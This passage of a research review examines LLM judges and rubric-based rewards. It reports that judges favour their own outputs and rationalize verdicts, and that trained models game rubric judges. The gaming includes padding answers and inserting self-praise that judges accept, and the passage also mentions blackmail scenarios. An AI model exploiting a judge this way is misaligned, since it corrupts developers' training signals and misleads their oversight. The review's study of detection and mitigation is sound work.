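| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.83 | 1.30 |

On IFEval, only the ratios for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B are clearly above 1. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is stronger, and most of the twelve judges favored their own code there.

GPT-5 can have a ratio of 20 and still be 97% accurate because it makes so few mistakes on other models' code. If it wrongly passed 1% of the tests that their code failed, it would wrongly pass about 20% of the tests that its own code failed. That makes it a poor auditor of its own code, though the cause may not be favoritism in the usual sense. A model that overlooks an edge case when writing code will probably overlook it again when judging the code.

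A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference on IFEval but didn't eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues also found that disagreement between judges helps identify the criteria most prone to self-preference, so an auditor with little time could start with those.

Asking about one criterion at a time made the bias slightly worse than asking about all of them together. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based judging, makes a separate call for each criterion and requires a written reason for every finding. The separate calls keep the judge from mixing up the criteria, but the written reasons don't guarantee that the findings are correct. The paper warns that such explanations are rationalizations after the fact and don't replace human review.

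### Verdicts that contradict their own findings

Even a judge with true findings can choose the wrong answer. *RubricBench* prints several cases in which judges with human-written rubrics did this.

In one example, the rubric requires a complete replacement for a function that places planets at random. Answer A contains the whole function, while Answer B shows only a patch and a separate alternative. The judge writes that B lacks a complete, reusable version but still chooses B because it explains the problem better.

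In another case, the rubric requires a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. Answer A is a screenplay, but its quarterback is fictional. Answer B names a real quarterback but places him in college football, and it isn't a screenplay. The judge notes that both answers fail the NFL requirement and chooses A because it meets four of the five criteria. *RubricBench* counts this as a mistake, but the choice is defensible because B also fails the screenplay requirement.

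A third judge found that two answers about drinking water met every criterion. It had to choose one, so it introduced a consideration that wasn't in the rubric.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. They are also the easiest failures to catch, because an auditor needs only the judge's text and a rule for combining the findings. A program can also apply that rule, so that the findings determine the overall verdict by design. Rubric-ARROW does this by calculating each answer's score from the separate criteria. But if training rewards only the overall verdict, the judge can learn to change its findings to produce the rewarded verdict.

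### What outcome-only training does to the findings

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured how this training affects a judge's findings. Their judge writes a list of criteria for each pair of answers. After each criterion, it writes A, B or "neutral" to show which answer that criterion favors, and at the end it chooses A or B. Each finding is therefore a single label with no supporting quotation.

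The judge, a small Qwen3 model, first learned this format by imitating 20,000 evaluations from the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The team then used GRPO to train two versions. One was rewarded only for the right final choice, while the other, STEP-GRM, was also supervised on its criteria and findings.

They tested both on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which professional annotators explain their preferences. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, turned those explanations into reference criteria and compared them with the judge's own. In the table, "agreement" is how closely the judge's criteria match the reference criteria, and "criterion-level accuracy" is how often the judge's finding on a matched criterion is right.

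| Version of the judge | Verdict accuracy | Agreement with human criteria | Criterion-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| STEP-GRM without rubric guidance | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| STEP-GRM without criterion reward | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Outcome-only training improved the verdicts by about 2 points but made the criteria less like the human ones and the findings less accurate. A developer who tracked only verdict accuracy would have missed that the written text had become less reliable for auditing.

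Chen and colleagues interpret this as rationalization, with cues such as length or style deciding the winner. Some of it could also be drift, because the outcome reward doesn't score the findings and this training had no KL penalty. Errors from rationalization should favor the chosen answer, while errors from drift should go in both directions.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* offers some evidence for rationalization. After outcome-only training, the share of a judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. A judge would be likely to do this if it chose a winner first and then looked for reasons to praise it. Vague, unverifiable reasons also became more common.

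That paper measures "rationale consistency", the average share of human annotators' reasons that the judge also gives. GPT-5 splits the annotators' explanations into separate reasons, and the judge lists its own, up to a fixed number such as five. Each of the judge's reasons can match at most one human reason, so one broad remark can't count for several. Training on outcomes alone lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.21, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing, which was outside the training data. The best of 19 leading models scored only about 0.4.

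It helps an auditor to see a judge's reasons, because a correct verdict can rest on poor ones. In one example, a user asks for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose the right answer. o3 notes that the other answer breaks the limit and never names the product. o3-mini praises the winner for its emoji and for a heading that says "Under 100 Characters", but doesn't check the length, so it would probably make the same choice if the heading were false.

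The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model hiding its real aims from its developers. These experiments don't show that, because o3-mini can reach the right verdict for a bad reason without intending to deceive.

### How often right verdicts have the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts come with reasons that don't match a reference explanation. The next table gives the results on HelpSteer3.

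| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Right verdicts with mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 72.9 | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 75.5 | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2% |
| RM-R1-32B, from an ordinary Qwen model | 75.1 | 32.9% |
| RM-R1-32B, from a long-reasoning model | 73.2 | 50.7% |

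Outcome-only training made the 14B judge's reasons worse but left the 8B judge's about the same, so it doesn't always do damage. Writing a rubric doesn't prevent the problem, since between a third and a half of RM-R1's correct verdicts had mismatched reasons, depending on the version.

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. It agreed well with human annotators, but the check covered only 53 cases. Gemini-3-Pro's own rate of mismatched reasons was only 5.6%, perhaps partly because its judgments resemble the references it wrote.

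The references are also open to question. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro summarized comments from human annotators. For the other two datasets, it was given the right verdict and told to justify it, falling back on tone or formatting if the answers had no important differences. So on those datasets, the references used to detect rationalization were themselves written to fit a verdict.

Pairwise judges often reach the right verdict through bad reasoning, partly because they have only two answers to choose from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found this to be common when models compared answers but very rare when they solved mathematics problems, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right result.

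### Rewarding the findings as well as the verdict

STEP-GRM adds two kinds of supervision during training. One comes from a probe, a separate 4B model that is given the request, both answers and a single criterion, and decides whether the criterion favors A, B or neither. It isn't given the judge's other criteria, findings or overall verdict. The team trained the probe before reinforcement learning began and then froze it, so the judge and the probe couldn't adapt to each other.

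If the judge writes $m$ criteria and the probe agrees with its findings on $n$ of them, the criterion reward is

$$R_{\text{crit}} = \frac{n}{m},$$

and the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{out}} + R_{\text{crit}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards the required format.

Suppose A is the better answer and the judge writes "A" after all four of its criteria, but the probe's findings are A, B, neutral and A. The judge earns 1 point for the verdict and 0.5 for the findings. It would have earned the full 2 points, before the format reward, if it had marked the second criterion as B and the third as neutral.

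The probe doesn't check whether a criterion is worth having. A judge could earn easy agreement with criteria such as "the answer is in English", which would be neutral for almost every pair. Reference rubrics help to prevent this. The judge first writes an evaluation as usual, and the same model then recalculates the probability of each token with a reference rubric added to the prompt. If $\Delta_t$ is the resulting change in the log-probability of token $t$, the token gets the weight

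$$g_t = \sigma(5\Delta_t).$$

A token that becomes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.97, and one that becomes half as likely gets 0.03. Training then uses these weights to make the supported tokens more likely when the rubric is absent. The finished judge needs neither the reference rubric nor the probe.

The table above shows that each part has a different effect. Without rubric guidance, agreement with the human criteria falls from 35.25 to 28.76, which is lower than before reinforcement learning. Without the criterion reward, criterion-level accuracy falls from 65.75 to 56.45. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, the full 4B version averages 79.7, compared with 78.3 for outcome-only training, so the findings improved without reducing accuracy.

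These results depend on models at every stage. The probe learned from findings in Qwen3.5-397B's evaluations, which the team had filtered only by whether the final verdict was right, so some findings may have been rationalizations. The reference rubrics in the training prompt also include labels showing which answer each criterion favors, so the guidance can convey verdicts as well as criteria. A model also computed the measures of agreement and criterion-level accuracy.

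Agreement remains low after training, at 35.25. The judge's criteria still miss most of what the annotators considered important, and about a third of its findings are wrong even on the criteria that match theirs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, also train a second model to check the judge's reasons. This model learns from 12,000 human critiques to list the key points that a good evaluation should cover, and then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If the judge matches $m$ points, misses $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its score is

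$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

The score is 0.75 when three points are matched and two are missing. If one of the two is incorrect instead of missing, the score is 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does.

When every evaluation of a pair reaches the wrong verdict, *EnGRICH* shows the judge the missing and incorrect points and asks it to revise one evaluation. It withholds the right verdict so that the judge can't just switch its choice. The method improved accuracy on all seven test sets. But most of the training pairs have no human critique. On those pairs, the second model is rewarded only for ranking evaluations with the right verdict above the others, so key points that reveal the winner would earn a high reward.

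The four methods differ in how they treat a correct verdict supported by bad reasons. The next table leaves out format rewards, and $\lambda$ is the weight *EnGRICH* gives to the key points.

| Method | Right verdict, good reasons | Right verdict, bad reasons | Wrong verdict, good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R-Align | 1 | 0 | 0 |
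| EnGRICH | $1+\lambda$ | 1 | 0 |
| STEP-GRM | 2 | 1 | 1 |

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, so the paper multiplies the two rewards.

### Changing the criteria and observing the verdict

These rewards don't show what causes a verdict. A judge could learn to write an expert's reasons and still choose the winner in some other way. To test whether the written criteria affect the verdict, a researcher has to change them while keeping the answers fixed.

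In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used a model to reverse physician-written criteria for 1,000 health conversations. Qwen2.5-7B then judged the same answers under both the original and reversed criteria. Its verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama.

Some of the verdicts that didn't flip may be correct, since an answer that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "advises against the drug". But the judge also did badly when the criterion stayed the same and only the answer changed, giving the expected pair of verdicts just 37.7% of the time when one answer was written to satisfy the criterion and the other to violate it. This small judge may be bad at checking answers in general, rather than especially likely to ignore its criteria.

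*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) studied a judge that reasons in internal vectors instead of written text. The researchers edited one criterion in the prompt to favor a chosen answer, and across 398 pairs the log-odds of that answer rose by 4.58 on average. A shift of that size would raise an answer's probability from 50% to 99%. Some of the effect appeared before any reasoning, so a criterion can influence the verdict without passing through the judge's reasoning.

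*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) replaced whole rubrics and found that 96% to 98% of correct reports passed hand-written checks, but only 2% to 8% passed model-written checks for the same tasks. Three different judges agreed to within a few points. The model-written checks required content that the tasks hadn't asked for, and a report had to pass every check. Under that rule, if 75% of correct reports pass each of ten independent checks, only about 6% pass overall.

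So criteria can strongly affect verdicts, especially when a fixed rule combines the findings. They may matter less when the judge itself weighs an ordinary rubric, since Kawabata and Sugawara found that most rubrics barely affected their judges.

All of these experiments supply the criteria in the prompt. Criteria that a judge writes itself, such as DeepSeek-GRM's principles, are harder to test. Researchers could edit the principles and let the judge continue, but an edit might have little effect because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that hand-written changes to models' reasoning had almost no effect when the models were deciding whether to commit blackmail or report wrongdoing. Alternatives sampled from the model itself had much larger effects.

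A better test would sample several lists of criteria for the same pair of answers and have the judge reach a verdict from each list several times. If the verdicts vary much more between lists than between repeated runs of the same list, the criteria affect the outcome. EvalPlanner's training traces already have this structure.

Another approach is to change something that shouldn't matter. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave judges pairs of summaries and changed only the labels attached to them. A label might wrongly say that a language model had written an older program's summary, or it might be a meaningless badge. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted with the labels.

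To address this, they make the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, before it states a preference. The judge can't edit these notes later and must base its scores only on them. This made verdicts and explanations much more stable. EvalPlanner's first training plans separate the criteria from the verdict in a similar way, since they were written without the answers. But if the judge can see a label while taking notes, the label can still influence which passages the judge quotes.

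Auditors can also test a stated reason by changing the answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a quality that supposedly explains a reward model's preference, adds it to the losing answer and removes it from the winning one, then scores both again. If a judge's stated reason for preferring an answer about wine stains is that it gets to the point, padding that answer should lower its score. If the score doesn't change, the stated reason is probably not the real one.

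### Using criteria to find mistakes

Written criteria let a developer trace errors to particular checks, which a single overall score does not. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* traces them with Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. Using reports already known to be good or bad, it credits each check for the bad reports it catches and penalizes it for the good ones it rejects. It also counts the bad reports that only that check catches.

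Letting a model revise its own rubric worked much less well. The model deleted 186 checks, 78 of which had caught something no other check caught. Only two of the 186 had contributed to rejecting good reports.

It is less clear how much written criteria help a person who only reads them. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarized the behavior of a judge of harmful content as a short set of rules and tested them on users. The users understood the judge only slightly better with the rules than with a simpler method, but they found the rules significantly more useful. This is a risk in an audit, because people may trust an explanation more than their understanding of it justifies.

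The study tested whether users understood the judge's general policy, not whether they could catch errors in individual verdicts. In *RubricBench*'s small test, people judged answers much less accurately with Gemini's criteria than with human ones, so a plausible rubric may mislead an auditor too. A direct test of the auditing claim would show two groups a mix of right and wrong verdicts and give only one group the criteria. It would then count how many wrong verdicts each group caught and how many right ones it rejected.

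## Training other models on self-written criteria

A judge that supplies training rewards can write hundreds of thousands of verdicts that nobody reads. Training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, so the model being trained can learn to exploit a mistake in the judge's criteria.

### From criteria to a reward

The simplest method is to check an answer against each criterion and add up the weights of those it meets. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

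$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this reward in GRPO. Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for each fault an answer avoids, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, the rubric makes up half of the reward, and format, citations and searching make up the rest.

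In a weighted sum, many small successes can outweigh one serious failure. Suppose a rubric for the wine stain question has one essential criterion, "recommends nothing that would set the stain", with a weight of 5, and eight minor criteria, such as numbered steps and a friendly tone, with a weight of 1 each.

| Answer | Essential criterion | Minor criteria | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water, nicely presented | 0 of 5 | 8 of 8 | 8/13 ≈ 0.62 |
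| Cold water, brief | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | 7/13 ≈ 0.54 |

The hot-water answer gets the higher reward. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, their advantages would be 1 and −1, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. So a narrow lead for the wrong answer would train the model as strongly as a wide one.

The rubric-writing prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes essential items as ones where "omission invalidates the response", but a weighted sum can still reward an answer that omits one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate that sets an answer's reward to 0 if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. The hot-water answer would get 0 under this rule. But one wrong "fail" on an essential criterion also reduces a good answer's reward to 0, and if every answer in a group fails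 the gate, GRPO gets no training signal from that group.

A judge can also rank answers instead of scoring them. To train models with C2, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, had the judge compare them in a tournament, and built 20,000 preference pairs from the results. They then used DPO on these pairs, this time to train the model that writes the answers. DPO uses only which answer won, so the margin and the judge's findings on particular criteria don't affect the training.

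### Criteria written once or written afresh

A knockout tournament among eight answers takes seven comparisons. C2's rubric writer reads both answers, so it has to write a new rubric for each comparison, which comes to 140,000 rubrics for 20,000 tournaments. A writer that sees only the request would need one rubric per tournament, or 20,000 in total, and developers could store them for later rounds of training.

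Stored rubrics are also more consistent. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, which makes sense only if they are judged by the same standard. If the judge writes new criteria for every comparison, the results can be circular, and the winner of a tournament would then depend on which answers were paired first. For example, a brief answer might beat a friendly one on brevity, the friendly one might beat a thorough one on tone, and the thorough one might beat the brief one on coverage.

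A stored rubric has the disadvantage that it stays the same throughout training. Once the model being trained finds a trick that satisfies a criterion, every later step rewards it. Yang and colleagues point out that many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", so opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can raise the score on thousands of prompts. Fresh criteria are harder to anticipate, but if the model writing them reads the answers first, the answers can sway it.

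In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) kept a stored rubric for each prompt and added criteria as the model changed. At each step, o3-mini compared eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version and turned the differences into about eight new criteria.

One of their examples shows why this might help. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility, a difference that only a comparison of the answers reveals.

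The next table gives their results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 |
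| Stored rubrics, model-written | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Stored rubrics, human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written, plus a fixed general list | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Human-written, plus criteria added in training | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The added criteria raised the ordinary win rate by 8.6 points over human-written rubrics alone. With length controlled, the gain shrank to 2.4 points, and a fixed list of general requirements did just as well. Stored rubrics of either kind produced no length-controlled gain, so the model probably learned mostly to write more from them. Rezaei and colleagues added new criteria only to the human-written rubrics, so it isn't clear how much such criteria would improve model-written ones.

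### Results with C2 and STEP-GRM

Kawabata and Sugawara compared C2 with a reasoning judge trained on the same preference data without rubrics. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, is a set of prompts on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Model | Judge used for DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | none | 12.8 | 13.3 |
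| Tulu3-8B | reasoning, no rubrics | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| Tulu3-8B | C2 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 37.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning, no rubrics | 38.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | C2 | 40.9 | 74.6 |

C2 scores higher in all four comparisons, and the gains are more convincing because the scores are corrected for length. For Qwen3-8B, C2's 2.7-point lead on AlpacaEval could partly be chance, but its lead on Arena-Hard is almost the same.

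C2's advantage as a judge was about the same for both models, yet the Tulu3 model gained twice as much from training with C2. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that Qwen3's eight answers to a prompt are too similar for a better judge to make much difference. So a judge's accuracy on benchmarks only roughly predicts its value in training.

C2 also uses more computation per verdict than the other judge, and nobody has compared the trained models when both judges use the same amount. No model was trained with ordinary self-written rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether rubrics would have helped without C2's special training.

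Chen and colleagues, who built STEP-GRM, used several judges to choose DPO pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Judge used for DPO | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| Prompted language model | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 | 37.7 |
| Skywork, a scalar model | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 | 47.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 | 47.1 |
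| STEP-GRM, 4B | 53.3 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| STEP-GRM, 8B | 56.6 | 47.7 | 42.1 | 48.8 |

The 8B judge leads the scalar model, Skywork, by 1.7 points on average, but that average counts AlpacaEval twice, once by ordinary win rate and once with length controlled. The lead is 2.9 points on the first measure and 0.6 on the second. Chen and colleagues write that the gains reflect better answers rather than longer ones, which is true of the gain over the starting model but much less true of the lead over Skywork.

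Writing criteria didn't always give an advantage here, since Rubric-RM only tied with the scalar model and the 4B version of STEP-GRM did slightly worse. The table also doesn't include a model trained with the outcome-only version of the same judge, so it's unclear whether more accurate findings on each criterion helped the trained model.

### How models exploit generated criteria

All of these results come from DPO on a fixed set of pairs, which gives a model little opportunity to find weaknesses in the judge. GRPO gives it far more opportunity because the judge keeps scoring new answers as the model changes.

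Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using stored rubrics that models had written. They ran the experiment once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured how much of the credit the judge had just started to give on individual criteria was rejected by all three members of a panel of stronger judges.

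With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrong credit rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts were undeserved passes. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore be very misleading, because training pushes the model toward answers that the judge gets wrong.

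The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size: the judge passed answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed content that the answer never stated, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Rezaei and colleagues describe a cruder trick from earlier work, in which the model praises itself, for example by writing that the following advice is the most relevant. The judge often accepts the claim.

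The rubric itself may also be incomplete, and a more accurate judge doesn't fix that. The panel compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model. With the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

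The trained model actually met more of the criteria, but its answers still got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded correctness or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than anticipating all the ways it could be bloated or subtly false. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench have a milder imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on correctness or omission.

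No people compared the answers in this experiment, and the panel may have its own biases. But a bias toward length, which is common in judges, can't explain why the panel preferred the original without rubrics, because the trained model's answers were much longer.

### What developers have tried against it

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers every 20 steps. On a science benchmark, the score from Claude peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600, while the training reward kept rising.

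Claude costs 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sample answers, and measure how likely the model is to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while training is still useful. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's best score.

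**Dropping criteria at random** makes a stored rubric less predictable. Yang and colleagues drop 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. Claude's average science score over steps 400 to 600 was 57.4 with half the criteria dropped, compared with 50.4 without dropout. The score still declined by 16.4 points, so dropout slows the gaming but doesn't stop it. The best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5, much higher than the late average with dropout.

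Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

**Separating checkable criteria from fuzzy ones** leaves fewer decisions to the judge. Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, train models on questions about images, using rubrics written by several leading models. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the right one. The extracting model gets neither the right value nor the image, so it can't fill in what the answer left out. A judge evaluates the remaining criteria.

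In a test on 1,000 deliberately bad answers, the system without the program gave undeserved credit on 21.2% of criteria for answers designed to fool it and on 15.1% for answers that never reached a conclusion. With the program, those rates fell to 18.0% and 11.5%, which still leaves many errors for a model to exploit. Accuracy on normal answers barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have shown the benefit.

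The full method beat training on final answers alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks. The method also includes the gate and other changes, so this gain isn't due only to the separation.

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) **compares answers under each criterion**. A model other than the judge first writes three to five fixed criteria for each prompt. The judge then compares every pair of the eight sampled answers on each criterion, which gives a table of win rates. The method gives more weight to criteria that separate the answers and less to criteria that largely repeat others.

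Instead of adding up the columns, the method measures each answer's distance $D^+$ from a profile with the best result on every criterion, and its distance $D^-$ from a profile with the worst. The reward, apart from a small bonus for format, is

$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}.$$

This changes the result of the wine stain example. Using only the rubric's own weights, the cold-water answer wins one criterion worth 5, and the hot-water answer wins six worth 1 each. A sum would favor the hot-water answer, 6 to 5. With a distance, its six wins count for only $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$, so the cold-water answer gets 0.67 and the hot-water answer 0.33. It would take more than 25 minor wins to outweigh the essential one. But if all eight answers recommended hot water, they would tie on the essential criterion, and the best-presented one could still earn a high reward.

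Qwen3-8B averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks after this training. It averaged 54.8 after GRPO with separately scored answers and 61.8 after the best rival method, which also compares answers in pairs, so most of the gain over GRPO seems to come from comparing pairs. With four criteria, the method needs 112 requests to the judge per prompt. Asking about all the criteria at once cuts this to 28, and the model still averaged 62.2.

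These figures are weak evidence about gaming, because the same Qwen model was the judge in training and in the final tests. If Qwen3-8B had learned to exploit that judge, its scores would also have risen.

**Revising the rubrics** is the most direct remedy for missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the model's errors. A revised rubric can drift from the prompt, so *MetaRubric* preserves the original requirements, and *AMARIS* (2026) fixes the wording of one set of criteria and lets another change. Computation is also a problem, as *Rubrics on Trial* improves the rubric for each request separately and needs more computation for every extra round.

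### What the laboratories report

Moonshot AI used rubric-based training for Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. According to Kimi's own page on K2, the model acts as its own critic and gives rubric-based feedback on tasks without checkable answers. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that Moonshot first trained K2 as a judge on a mix of public and in-house preference data. One copy of K2 then answers prompts, and another compares the answers in pairs.

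But K2 judges by predefined rubrics, not by criteria that it writes for each prompt. These include a core rubric and human-annotated rubrics, according to *Kimi K2*, a set of notes on the technical report. Some of the rules look like defences against gaming. A tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean mentions bans on opening praise and on justifications, which should catch the self-praise that fools other judges. K2 is therefore evidence only that a laboratory trusts a model to apply predefined criteria.

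Reports of training on model-written criteria come from company researchers working with existing open models. Besides Yu and colleagues at Huawei, these researchers include Shen and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba. Shen and colleagues used criteria written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In both cases, the criteria came from models other than the one being trained. DeepSeek researchers helped build DeepSeek-GRM, but a paper about a judge doesn't establish which released models were trained on that judge's rewards.
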